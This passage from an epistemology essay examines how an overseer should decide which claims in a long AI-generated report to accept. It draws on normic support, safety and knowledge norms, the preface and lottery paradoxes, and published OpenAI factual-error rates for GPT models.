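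Human memory also makes mistakes, yet Silva lists it among the standard sources of normic support. If a leading model put Paris in Spain, its developers would look for a fault. Silva's question about function has two possible answers, depending on how the model was trained. If training rewarded confident guesses, a false date is the sort of output it encouraged, and truth is a frequent by-product, like the sound of the heart. If training taught the model to decline whenever it lacks good grounds, a confident falsehood is a malfunction. So a recalled claim can have normic support when the fact is well known and the model reliably abstains on facts that aren't. An overseer who sees only "founded in 1987" can't tell whether those conditions hold, and should treat an obscure supplier's founding date like the claim that a lottery ticket will lose, which lacks normic support however probable it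 is.

A quotation with a working link looks much better, but the link shows only that a page exists. If the system copied the sentence from the page, a misquotation would need an explanation, such as a later change to the page or a conversion program that scrambled the text. If the model composed the sentence from memory and then attached a plausible link, the words may be wrong without any such explanation. Both cases look the same in the finished report, but a program that searches the linked page for the exact words can distinguish them. After a match, the page would lack those words only if something had gone wrong. The match doesn't establish that the system understood the words, however. It may have quoted the losing side's argument in a lawsuit as if it were the court's ruling, and whether such a misreading needs a special explanation again depends on how the system reads documents.

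Suppose the system writes a short program to add up twelve months of revenue, runs it, and reports the total. If the log shows the program, the inputs and the output, a wrong sum would mean a fault in the machine or the software, which would be highly abnormal. But the claim in the report is that the company earned that amount, and supporting that claim also requires the system to have picked the right column and the right year. Picking the wrong one could be seen as a particular mistake with a particular cause, like a witness confusing two logos, or as one of the errors that the model makes at a low, steady rate whenever it writes code. Either way, by Smith's rule about conjunctions, the total has no more support than the weakest step leading to it. Correct addition doesn't make up for a monthly figure that the system recalled from memory. And if the overseer has no log, only the system's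 statement that it ran a program, the calculation may never have taken place.

Smith's approximate version suggests that an overseer can settle some of these cases by collecting a system's past errors of one kind and looking for their causes. If 95 of 100 false quotations trace to altered pages or the wrong file, quotations from that system have approximate normic support. If most of its false dates have no particular cause, its dates lack that support. Di Bello notes that cross-examination tests possible explanations for an error, so it has nothing to test when evidence lacks normic support. Similarly, a checker can inspect a log or reopen a page, but can check a bare recalled date only by finding the answer somewhere else.

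Normic support does not replace the probability threshold. Suppose a system reads figures from old scans and gets 30% of them wrong, each time because of a crease or a smudge. Every error has its own explanation, just like Tim's late arrivals, so the figures could pass the normic test even though they are too unreliable to use in a budget. Smith recognises the same problem with eyewitnesses, since many things can distort their reports, and he offers normic support only as a necessary condition. The sensible rule for overseers is to require both normic support and a high enough probability, but this rule gives up the closure that made normic support attractive for long reports.

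### Accepting all 200 claims at once

Suppose every claim in the 200-claim report has normic support. Then, by the two-line argument, the claim that the whole report is correct also has normic support, even though its probability is 13%. If normic support were sufficient for acceptance, the overseer could accept that claim.

Smith (2020), in *The Hardest Paradox for Closure*, addresses this result. In the lottery, he denies that anyone may believe that a particular ticket has lost. In the preface case, he denies that the author may believe the book contains an error. The record of similar books makes an error very likely, but the absence of errors would need no explanation. This keeps the author's beliefs consistent, but it also means that the author may believe the book contains no errors, which Smith calls "a serious cost". He doubts that giving up closure would be better. He argues that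 it is hard to say what it would mean to believe each of many claims without believing them all. Someone who writes "true" beside every claim in a logic exercise and then hesitates over their conjunction seems not to understand "and".

That argument is weaker when applied to acceptance. An overseer can easily let staff use each of the 200 claims for its own purpose and still refuse to sign a guarantee that the whole report is correct, since the two policies have different consequences. By the formula for thresholds, accepting the whole report at 13% is beneficial on average only if a false acceptance loses less than about 15% of what a true one gains, which is the case for few decisions. An overseer who requires high probability as well as normic support will refuse the guarantee, and Smith grants that closure fails under this combined rule.

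The hardest paradox, which Backes and Praolini each devised in 2019, blocks Smith's answer to the preface paradox. In Praolini's version, an author sends a book of well-supported claims to a publisher whose referee knows everything and never lies. The referee replies that exactly one claim is false. The author now has to believe that the book contains an error, so either closure fails or some of the claims have lost their support.

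Smith chooses the second option and argues that only the weakest claims lose their support. He imagines a party guest who tells an expert on primates three things, one from an encyclopaedia, one from a newspaper and one overheard in conversation. The expert says that something the guest said is wrong, but is called away before she can say what. The guest may reasonably keep the first two beliefs and drop the third. An overseer who learns that a report contains a single unidentified error could likewise set aside the dates recalled from memory and keep the figures that come with a log. This advice is useful when the claims differ in quality.

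Littlejohn and Dutant, in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, describe a patient at an eye test who reads out a long series of letters, all of them perfectly clear. The doctor tells her she did very well and made only one mistake. If one answer loses its support and the rest keep theirs, something she can't detect has singled it out. If all the answers are on a par, she can no longer justifiably believe any of them, only that all but one were right. Littlejohn and Dutant find the first result arbitrary and the second too sceptical.

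The sceptical result is especially awkward for a report. Suppose an auditor checks 200 equally good quotations against their sources, finds exactly one mismatch, and then loses the record of which one it was. Each quotation was 99% likely to be accurate before the audit and is 99.5% likely to be accurate now. But on Smith's principle, all 200 have lost their normic support, so the overseer may no longer accept any of them, even though there were fewer errors than expected.

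Littlejohn and Dutant illustrate the problem with a judge who learns that one of her many convictions was a mistake but can't tell which. If she may no longer believe that any particular person she convicted is guilty, she is in the same position as someone who knows only that 99 of the 100 men in the yard attacked the guard. Smith's account then loses its main attraction, the contrast between testimony and statistics. They consider judging each claim only by the evidence relevant to it, so that learning of one error somewhere doesn't count against any particular conviction. That preserves the contrast but gives up closure and most of the rest of Smith's logic, including the rule that anyone who may believe two claims together may believe each of them.

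Their other objection concerns sentences such as "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", which nobody can sensibly believe. Suppose some evidence supports a claim without supporting the further claim that one knows it. Under one of Smith's rules, new information leaves the support in place unless the evidence already supported the denial of that information. So a person who then learns that she doesn't know the claim is true still has support for it, and therefore for the whole absurd sentence. The objection does less damage to a rule for acceptance than to Smith's account of belief, because a builder can sensibly plan on the highest estimates without knowing that they are right.

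Littlejohn and Dutant would still use normality, but to explain knowledge rather than to explain justification directly. They propose that a person knows something if her way of forming the belief would lead only to true beliefs in every case at least as normal as her own. A belief is then justified if it stands in the right relation to knowledge, for example if it is probable enough that she is in a position to know it. Even after the doctor's remark, the patient can pass that test for each letter on its own, although she certainly doesn't know that she read them all correctly.

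## Knowledge: accept only what one is in a position to know

Most people would say that the owner of a lottery ticket doesn't know it will lose, even at odds of a million to one. Many philosophers agree, and conclude that nobody should accept a claim without being in a position to know it. A person is in a position to know something if their evidence is good enough that they would know it just by forming the belief. Timothy Williamson's book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) is the best-known defence of knowledge as the standard for belief.

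In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley argue that you should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if you know it. They point out that people already criticise one another for acting without knowledge. For example, a doctor who uses a needle without knowing it is safe is negligent, even if the needle turns out to be clean and the doctor felt very confident.

The rule applies even when the decision is a good one. In one of Hawthorne and Stanley's examples, someone is offered five dollars for a lottery ticket worth two dollars on average, and sells it on the grounds that it will lose. Selling is right, but they maintain that "I will lose" is a bad reason for it, and that the owner should reason from the odds instead.

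So the rule allows acting under uncertainty. A person who knows that rain is likely can take an umbrella for that reason, whereas someone who knew it would rain might cancel the walk. Similarly, an overseer with a good record of the system's past accuracy can use "this date is about 96% likely to be right" as a premise without using "the lawsuit began in March". Any conclusion the overseer draws from the first premise then reflects the risk of error, which the second premise leaves out. According to *Must We Act Only on What We Know?*, the controversial part of the rule is the claim that anything less than knowledge is not enough.

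### Safety and reliability

One popular explanation of why the ticket's owner doesn't know is that the belief isn't safe. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how it was formed. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, names Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa as the main defenders of safety as a condition for knowledge, though they define safety differently. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) introduces the idea with a standard example, a clock that stopped at 8:14. Someone who happens to look at it at 8:14 gets the time right, but would have got it wrong a minute later.

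Philosophers often put this in terms of possible worlds, which are ways things could have gone. A belief is safe if it is true in all the nearby worlds in which the person forms it in the same way. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, says that a world in which your lottery ticket wins is very near, because only a few coloured balls would have to fall slightly differently. A person who reads the winning number in a respected newspaper can know that the ticket lost, because such newspapers take great care to print the number correctly.

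Statistical reliability is the share of cases that turn out right. To distinguish it from safety, Pritchard describes a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. He compares the parachute to a car that barely starts each morning. Both are reliable but not safe, because each success could easily have been a failure.

Safety also differs from probability when claims are combined. If each of 200 beliefs is true in every nearby world, so is their conjunction, just as normic support passes from separate claims to the whole. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, accepts that people can, in extreme cases, know things that are objectively improbable. An overseer could therefore know that the 200-claim report is entirely correct, even though the probability of that is only 13%. But this is possible only if the report has no errors,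 and the overseer can't tell which reports are free of them.

### Pritchard's argument about generative AI

Pritchard uses the distinction to argue that nobody can get knowledge just by trusting generative AI, even though most of what it produces is accurate. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is appropriate to rely on a source only if the source could not easily be wrong.
2. A belief is knowledge only if, formed as it was, it could not easily have been false.
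3. Generative AI is usually right but could easily be wrong.
4. So it is not appropriate to rely on generative AI, and a belief that rests only on its word is not knowledge.

The threshold rule would also reject the parachute that is supposed to support the first premise. A parachute that fails once in a hundred jumps is terrible however it fails, because dying is far more than 99 times as bad as a jump is good. Pritchard also says that skydivers carry a reserve so that they could not easily be left without a parachute, not because the main one is unreliable, but the reserve improves the odds too. If each parachute fails once in a hundred times and the failures are independent, both will fail only once in 10,000.

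Comparing two cases with the same odds makes it easier to see what safety adds. Suppose one factory makes parachutes that all barely open, and each fails on one jump in a hundred. Another makes perfect parachutes but sends out one pack in a hundred with nothing inside. Someone taking a new pack off the shelf has a 99% chance of survival with either factory, so they have no obvious reason to prefer one. But an inspector can find and throw away the second factory's empty packs, and a customer who has jumped once knows that their own pack isn't empty, whereas the first factory's parachutes all need a new design.

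AI errors can follow either pattern. If a system is accurate about published accounts and makes nearly all its mistakes about lawsuits, an overseer can accept its claims about accounts and check those about lawsuits. If every claim could easily have been wrong, the overseer has no such way to decide which ones to check. So safety matters to an overseer mainly because it affects what they can do about errors. For a single decision that has to be made now, without more information, it seems to be enough that a claim is likely to be true, provided that the threshold for accepting it reflects how bad a mistake would be.

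The second premise is widely but not universally accepted. Stephen Hetherington has argued against Pritchard that knowledge can include luck. Lotteries also raise a difficulty. People seem to know, from long experience, that the office lights will come on in the morning. But if a win is a near possibility because only a few balls have to fall differently, a failed switch may be one too, since only a small piece of metal has to crack. *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* (2020) argues that safety accounts struggle to exclude the lottery belief without excluding ordinary knowledge of this kind, and that Pritchard's solution fails.

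Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is nearby if its probability is above some level. This works well for a court that knows only that one company runs 80% of the buses, because the 20% chance that the bus was another company's is too high to ignore. But a lottery ticket's one-in-a-million chance of winning might well fall below the level, and its owner would then have a safe belief that it will lose. Safety may then be another probability threshold.

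### Does generative AI go wrong easily?

Pritchard supports the third premise with hallucinations, in which a system invents facts and sometimes the sources for them. He notes that systems usually withdraw a false claim as soon as a user objects. A confused expert or a liar would be more likely to defend it, so he concludes that the system was unconcerned with truth, which he calls "epistemic indifference", a phrase from the historian Johan Fredrikzon. He also describes programs that label one image correctly and then mislabel another that looks identical to humans.

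This evidence is uneven. A system that gives in to any objection would withdraw true claims as readily as false ones, so withdrawal alone doesn't show how the original answer came about. The image example comes from a 2019 paper in which researchers deliberately altered a single pixel to fool an image classifier. Vandenburgh, discussing the same paper, argues that vulnerability to such attacks makes a belief unsafe only if attackers are likely to be around. People can know that an animal is a zebra even though somebody could have painted a mule to look like one.

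Pritchard's sources on AI errors date from 2019 to 2025, and he gives no error rates. Tests by Kalai and colleagues showed that wrong answers to short factual questions were still common in early 2026. But even an up-to-date error rate for such questions would be little help in judging how reliably a system copies a number from a company's accounts.

A model also goes wrong more easily on facts that appear rarely in its training text. Similarly, Pritchard's newspaper prints plenty of mistakes, but readers can know the lottery result from it because it takes special care over that number. Pritchard's third premise is plausible for obscure facts that a model recalls from memory, but it is too broad as a claim about everything that generative AI produces.

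### Which method produced the claim?

Whether a belief is safe also depends on how one describes the method that formed it. Suppose an overseer believes a revenue figure from the 200-claim report. The method could be described as "believing an AI system", "believing this system about published accounts", or "believing this system about published accounts after a program has matched the figure to the filing". The first method could easily lead to a false belief, and the third probably could not. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right description the generality problem. A narrow enough description makes any true belief safe, because a method such as "believing this system when it gives the correct figure" never leads to error.

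Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, assesses what he calls an arrangement, meaning a language model together with any records, tools, checkers and reviewers that are active for a particular task. Anything that can't correct the output is not part of the arrangement, so an encyclopaedia on the overseer's shelf doesn't count if nobody opens it.

One of his examples is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory may produce it with a calibrated instrument, whose logs and reference standards would expose a mistake. A language model working only from text may produce the same sentence because numbers like that are common in such reports. The sentence means the same thing and may be true in both cases, but only the laboratory has a way to detect when it is false. Similarly, a model that writes code has a way to detect mistakes if it runs the code and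 reads the error messages, but not if it stops after writing it.

Reynolds expects each addition to help only with the errors it can expose. Letting a system search records should help when it lacks a record, and having it compare several of its own answers should help when those answers are inconsistent. He proposes to test these predictions on new combinations of tools and tasks. They also suggest that an overseer describing the method behind a claim should include every check that could have stopped the claim if it had been false. A program that matches quotations word for word is therefore part of the method behind "the ruling contains these words", but it adds nothing to the safety of "the court ruled for the company".

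Pritchard denies only that trusting generative AI is a route to knowledge. Someone who combines an output with independent support can still know that it is true, and he recommends that users stay alert to hallucinations and scrutinise what they read. But alertness makes a belief safe only if it would have caught the error, and false claims in a long report usually read just like true ones. It is also unclear whether overseers are merely trusting AI when they accept a claim that the system has already checked against the filing. If the check was independent of the model that wrote the claim, their belief has much the same support as if they had run the check themselves. On that reading, Pritchard's conclusion applies to unchecked output, and many of the systems that people now use for research can still be assessed case by case.

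### Features, functions and people who answer for machines

Vandenburgh argued in 2023 that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Vandenburgh's main example is a program that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Its positive and negative training images came from different collections, so it picked up differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Researchers then made images that combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from COVID-19 patients' X-rays, and the program did worse on them. Its correct diagnoses could easily have been wrong, even if it was highly accurate in the original tests.

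Even a program that never detects a disease can be highly accurate. If 2% of patients have the disease, the program is right 98% of the time. Vandenburgh compares relying on such a program to blaming a bus company because of its market share. In both cases, the evidence isn't good enough to justify ending the investigation or acting.

On this account, safety depends on where people use the program. A program that mistakes SARS for COVID-19 may still provide knowledge in a hospital that never sees SARS. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct COVID-19 diagnoses are unsafe, because the program could easily have given the same output for a SARS patient. This account is more useful to an overseer than a verdict on generative AI as a whole, because it shows what to test. Vandenburgh also holds that a program can use an irrelevant feature in its calculations and still be safe if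 changing that feature would never make the answer wrong.

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, hold that an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come with its function. They require nothing about what users can know. The function may come from the designers' intentions or from the past benefits that explain why people keep making such systems, and the benefits take priority if the two conflict. For instance, a cancer detector whose design leaves out the simplest tumours may work as planned, but it isn't trustworthy. How strong the disposition must be depends on the context.

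This account could help a hospital choose between two detectors, but it doesn't settle whether a doctor should accept a particular diagnosis. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, doubts that the account extends straightforwardly beyond cases like cancer detection. A general-purpose language model seems like a hard case because people use it for tasks as different as poems and audits, and it is unclear which function determines its obligations.

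Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's output can justify a belief only if a person takes responsibility for it. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means committing oneself to defend it. They conclude that machines can't assert anything, because machines can't be held responsible. Brandom's example is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as one could from a light sensor, but the parrot hasn't made a claim it could defend.

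The example also shows a weakness in their conclusion. If the parrot is reliable, its squawk is evidence whether or not anyone vouches for it. Sparrow and Flenady would reply that anyone who infers something from the squawk takes responsibility for that inference. They also allow that a person of sound judgement may vouch for a machine after watching it work reliably for long enough, even without understanding how it works. This makes the requirement fairly easy to meet, since the overseer can do the vouching.

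In discussing trust between people, Pritchard describes a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. Her pupils may feel betrayed when they find out, but he says that they can and should rely on what she taught them. If good information doesn't require a sincere speaker, it probably doesn't require one who can be held responsible either. A pharmacist's signature on an AI-written dose makes the dose more likely to be right only if having to sign leads the pharmacist to check it. The signature also shows who has to answer for the dose if it is wrong. Sparrow and Flenady warn that institutions may unjustly hold people responsible for outputs they had no means of verifying.

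### An overseer who can't tell whether they know

The knowledge rule is hard to follow because people often can't tell whether they know something. If 198 of the 200 claims are true, the overseer may be in a position to know many of them, but the two false ones look the same. Hawthorne and Stanley respond that someone who acts on a claim without knowing it has broken the rule, but may have a good excuse if they couldn't have been expected to realise that they didn't know. This is a reasonable way to assign blame afterwards, but it doesn't help an overseer who still has to decide which claims to accept.

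Dutant and Littlejohn (2023), in *What is rational belief?*, propose a rule that an overseer can follow, which is to believe what one is likely enough to be in a position to know. They begin by counting a belief as good only if it is knowledge, so that a lucky truth is no better than an error. Let k be the probability that a person is in a position to know a claim. Let L be the cost of believing something without knowing it, and G the cost of failing to believe something one could have known. By the same reasoning as for the threshold rule, believing is at least as good as suspending judgement when

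k ≥ L / (G + L)

The probability of knowing has simply replaced the probability of truth. Dutant and Littlejohn assume that L is at least as large as G but not vastly larger, so the threshold is at least one half but well short of certainty. An overseer can't always assume that L is not vastly larger than G, as the drug dose example showed.

The rule treats lotteries and reports differently. The ticket's owner can be sure she isn't in a position to know that it will lose, so k is 0, however long the odds. Now suppose someone answers 200 quiz questions and then hears that she knew all but one of the answers. Like the patient at the eye test, she may go on believing each answer, because k is 0.995 for each. But if two equally good contestants answer one question each and learn that exactly one of them didn't know the answer, k is only 0.5 for each, and Dutant and Littlejohn think both should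 suspend judgement.

Their rule can forbid a belief that the strict rule allows. Williamson gives the example of a clock with no markings, whose minute hand can point to any of 60 positions. A person looking at it can judge the position to within one minute. If the hand is at 2, the most she can know is that it is somewhere from 1 to 3. But for all she knows, it is at 1, in which case she could know only that it is from 0 to 2, or at 3, in which case she could know only that it is from 2 to 4. She knows that it is from 1 to 3 only if it is at 2, which is one of three equally likely positions given what she knows. So she does know it, but the chance that she does is only one in three.

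Williamson's description of the case is controversial. If it is right, the strict rule lets her rely on "from 1 to 3", but Dutant and Littlejohn's rule does not. Their rule is better for an overseer, who can act only on the information available. They make a similar point about a reader who has two editions of an encyclopaedia and uses the older one, although the newer one corrects several errors. The reader may well gain knowledge, but she takes a needless risk. An overseer also takes a needless risk by relying on an old model when a more accurate one is available at the same price.

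Under the rule, an overseer should also respond to evidence about how a claim was produced. Dutant and Littlejohn, in *Defeaters as Indicators of Ignorance*, treat evidence against a belief as evidence that one isn't in a position to know it. Suppose the overseer learns that the system's search tool was off while it wrote the section on lawsuits. If such claims were still 96% accurate in the past when the tool was off, their probability of being true hasn't changed. But the chance that the overseer can know them from the report has fallen, because the system must have recalled or guessed them.

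Estimating k is the hard part. Knowledge requires truth, so k can never exceed the probability that the claim is true. To estimate how much lower k is, one can adapt the X-ray test and change things that shouldn't matter, such as by rewording the question or asking it in a fresh conversation. If the system gives the correct date in one run and a different date in the next, it could easily have been wrong the first time. Suppose that 96% of the lawsuit claims are true but a quarter of the true ones change when someone rewords the question. Then k is at most 0.96 × 0.75, or 0.72. It could be lower, because a system may repeat a lucky guess every time.

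With a threshold of 0.9, the overseer would accept these claims if they only had to be probably true, but refuse them if they had to be probably known. If the pension fund gains G from each true claim and loses 9G from each false one, accepting all 40 lawsuit claims in the report gains it 40 × (0.96 − 0.04 × 9)G, or 24G, on average. The fund benefits from a correct date even if the system got it right by luck, so if the 96% figure is dependable, an overseer who follows the knowledge rule gives up that gain.

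Like any track record, however, the figure may not hold next year. Answers that change with the wording of the question may be the first to go wrong when the company, the country or the version of the model changes. An overseer can test this by recording which of this year's answers changed when the question was reworded, then checking whether the same kinds of claim are less accurate in next year's reports.

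## Reports as preface cases: accepting each claim while expecting an error

An overseer can accept every claim in a good report, one at a time, and still have excellent evidence that the report contains an error. The author in Makinson's example had such evidence because readers had found mistakes in earlier books. For an AI system, the evidence can come from the developer's tests. OpenAI, for example, has measured how many of its models' claims are false and how many of their answers contain a false claim.

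### Two error rates for the same answers

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses this method. A language model with web access looks for factual errors in answers to prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI then calculates the share of all claims that contain a factual error and the share of responses that contain at least one major factual error. Each response is a short report, so these are error rates for claims and for reports, though the second rate excludes minor errors.

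According to the news site Aigazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims and 5.8% of its responses contained errors. OpenAI's own statements fit these figures. OpenAI puts the model's claim-level error rate below 1% in each of five fields when it can browse the web. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), reports that 93.9% of the model's answers had no errors when it could search, so 6.1% had at least one. The same subtraction for the previous model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, gives 8.8%, exactly Aigazine's figure. Without search, 12% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers contained an error.

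OpenAI warns that the models that looked for these errors may make errors themselves. This matters a lot when the rates are so low. If the grading model wrongly marked one true claim in 200 as false, those mistakes would account for about 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points. The grading model may also miss errors, which would make the measured rate too low.

### Claims per response and clusters of errors

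Together, the two rates imply that the average response makes at least 7.25 claims, however the errors are distributed. Every response with a major error contains at least one false claim, so 100 responses must contain at least 5.8 false claims. If 0.8% of claims are false, those 100 responses must make at least 5.8 / 0.008 = 725 claims.

If errors are independent, all of them are major and all responses are equally long, the rates imply 7.4 claims per response, barely more than the minimum. If each response made 20 claims, independent errors would leave 15% of responses with at least one false claim. The reported 5.8% would then mean that errors cluster in the same responses or that many are minor. Large differences in length between responses would also lower the share of responses with an error.

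An earlier chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, also gives the number of correct claims per response. The last column below adds a calculation of how many responses would contain a false claim if errors were independent and all responses were the same length.

| Model | False claims | Responses with a major false claim | Correct claims per response | Responses with any false claim, if independent |
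|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |

The average gpt-5-thinking response makes about 7.5 claims, of which 0.34 are false. Many of these false claims were probably minor errors in responses that had no major error. If they were all in the 4.8% of responses with a major error, each of those responses would contain about seven, and nearly everything in it would be false. Some clustering is likely, since a model that misreads a question will often get several claims wrong, but we can't tell from the chart how much.

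The way OpenAI measures errors seems to have changed as well. In that chart, GPT-5 Thinking gets 4.5% of claims wrong and makes a major error in 4.8% of responses. Aigazine's figures for the same model, from the later card, are 1.1% and 7.3%. A change in the model alone is unlikely to have cut one rate by three-quarters while raising the other by half. Different prompts, a different grader or a new way of dividing text into claims might explain the difference. An overseer therefore shouldn't compare rates from different tests, and should be even more careful about applying any of them to a pension fund's company reports.

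### Better claims in longer answers

In 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on prompts from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. According to *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error. The gap was wider for GPT-5.5, whose claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's but whose responses contained an error only 3% less often, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. Read literally, the 23% means that GPT-5.4 got at most 81% of its claims right on these prompts, since a 23% improvement on 81% is about 100%.

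When most reports contain an error, lowering the claim-level error rate reduces the report-level rate by a smaller proportion, even if responses stay the same length. Halving the claim-level rate in the 200-claim report, from 1% to 0.5%, reduces the share of reports with an error only from 87% to 63%. A fund that needs the whole report to be right therefore gets much less than the full benefit it would get if it used only single facts from the report.

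OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) redefined the report-level rate to count any factual error rather than only major ones. This makes the two rates easier to compare with each other but harder to compare with the 2025 rates. On three sets of difficult prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant. On financial, medical and legal prompts, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports 68% fewer responses with at least one error.

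OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of responses with any error and the share that repeat the particular error a user had flagged. OpenAI reports that the model makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither measure is the share of individual claims that are wrong. Without that figure, an overseer can't tell how much of the improvement comes from more accurate claims and how much from making fewer of them. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

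### How many claims make a preface case

According to the GPT-5.2 figures, about 94% of ChatGPT answers contain no major error, so an overseer with a threshold of 0.9 can accept that a whole answer is free of them. A single answer is therefore hardly a preface case. But if someone pastes twelve such answers into one brief, and their errors are independent, the brief is more likely than not to contain a major error. If 0.8% of individual claims are false and errors are independent, a 200-claim report would contain a false claim about 80% of the time.

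The philosophers James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens worked out how long a report has to be before the threshold rule produces an outright inconsistency. Their paper is *The Preface, the Lottery, and the Logic of Belief* (1999). (This is not the Hawthorne who wrote with Stanley.) Suppose an overseer accepts n claims, each with a probability of at least t. Each is false with a probability of at most 1 − t, so the probability that at least one is false is at most n(1 − t). To accept "at least one is false" as well, the overseer needs that probability to reach t:

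n(1 − t) ≥ t, so n ≥ t / (1 − t)

With a threshold of 0.99, this gives 99 claims, or 100 if a probability must exceed the threshold rather than just reach it. This minimum is enough only if no two errors ever occur together, as in a lottery where two tickets can't both win. Independent errors sometimes coincide, which leaves more reports with no errors, so the overseer needs many more claims. The last column of this table assumes that each claim's probability is exactly at the threshold.

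| Threshold | Fewest claims possible | Claims needed if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 6,905 |

The 200-claim report is well above the minimum of 99 but far short of the 459 needed when errors are independent.

The result also implies that if an editor signs off each of 50 claims and accepts that at least one of them is wrong, the editor's threshold can't be higher than 50/51, or about 0.98. An editor who thought their threshold was 0.999 has either used a lower one than they realised or misjudged some of the probabilities.

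### What one checked claim reveals about the others

When an author confirms one statement in a book, that is usually a small sign that they were careful with the rest. In a lottery, by contrast, learning that one ticket has lost makes each remaining ticket slightly more likely to win. This difference between prefaces and lotteries matters to anyone who checks part of a report.

The four systems below all get 1% of claims wrong in reports of 200 claims. The last two columns show how likely a second claim is to be true after the overseer has checked a first, randomly chosen claim.

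| Where the false claims are | Reports with an error | Second claim true, if the first is true | Second claim true, if the first is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one report out of every 100 | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| Half of reports have 0.2% false claims, half have 1.8% | 65% | 99.01% | 98.36% |
| Independent, 1% in every report | 87% | 99% | 99% |
| Exactly two in every report | 100% | 98.99% | 99.50% |

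One check makes little difference except in the first row, but many checks can make a larger difference. Suppose the overseer checks 100 claims and finds them all true. With the system in the second row, the report is now probably one of the better ones, and each remaining claim is about 99.5% likely to be true. If errors are independent, the probability stays at 99%. If every report has exactly two errors, both must be in the unchecked half, so the probability falls to 98%. In that case, once the overseer has found 198 claims true, the last two must be false.

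Real reports probably resemble the second row more than the last. A poor search or a misread filing can spoil several claims at once, and a system is unlikely to make the same number of errors every time. But a similar effect could occur if someone knew that a report contained an error, perhaps because its balance sheet didn't balance. Each check that found no error would then make the unchecked claims seem more likely to be wrong.

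The philosopher John Pollock used this difference to solve the two paradoxes differently. He developed the idea of collective defeat, notably in *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995). In a lottery, the odds give the owner of ticket 1 a reason to think it will lose. But they give equally good reasons to think every other ticket will lose, and since one ticket must win, those reasons together imply that ticket 1 will win. The same argument applies to every ticket. Since the reasons are equally strong for each one, the owner should not conclude that any particular ticket will lose.

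In a preface case, this argument undermines itself. To argue that claim 1 is false, the overseer would have to assume that the other 199 are true and that the report contains an error. But the overseer expects an error because most reports of this kind contain one, and few do when the other 199 claims are true. If errors are independent, assuming those 199 claims are true lowers the chance of an error from 87% to 1%. For the system in the second row of the table, it lowers the chance from 65% to about 0.3%. So on Pollock's account, the overseer can accept all 200 claims.

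This explains well how the two kinds of evidence differ, but it is a poor rule for an overseer. If the system always makes exactly two errors, the overseer has to drop all 200 claims, even though 99% of them are true. If the errors are independent, the overseer may keep claims that are just as accurate. A fund that uses each claim for a separate decision would do equally well on average with either system. Dropping all the claims in the first case is as harsh as Smith's verdict on the auditor who loses track of a single mismatch. Pollock also wanted to keep ordinary deduction from several premises. With independent errors, an overseer who keeps all 200 claims and may combine them could then deduce that the report is flawless, although the probability of that is only 13%. Something else has to block that conclusion.

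### Keeping each claim and limiting the conjunction

Kyburg would accept each of the 200 claims but not the claim that they are all true. In a 1970 paper, he called the urge to conjoin everything one accepts "conjunctivitis", though he had no objection to a conjunction that was itself probable enough. With a threshold of 0.95 and independent errors, the overseer may accept any five claims together, because the probability that all five are true is 0.951, but not six, because the probability drops to 0.941. If the company's annual revenue is the sum of twelve monthly figures from the report, the chance that all twelve are right is only 0.886, so the fund may rely on any one month's figure but not on all twelve together.

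His rule suits people who look up single facts in a report. It is harder to apply for an analyst writing a conclusion, who must know how many claims the conclusion depends on. A report may not show whether its statement that the company is "well placed to repay its debts" depends on three of its claims or on sixty.

Makinson offers a compromise that allows such conclusions. He treats conjunction as a "lossy" rule, which people may use if they accept that the result is less reliable than the premises. The loss is limited, because the chance of an error in a conjunction is never more than the sum of the chances of error in its parts. If two claims are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that both are true is at least 98%, whether or not their errors are related. With a third such claim, the minimum is 97%. With 100, it is zero, although the chance that all are true is still about 37% if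 their errors are independent.

This rule therefore guarantees nothing about the conjunction of all 200 claims, but it still guarantees that a conclusion drawn from four of them is at least 96% probable. Makinson considers conjunction unreliable in reasoning without numbers too. An overseer who can't estimate the probability of each claim should still put less trust in a conclusion that needs 40 claims than in one that needs four of the same quality.

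### Refusing to accept merely probable claims

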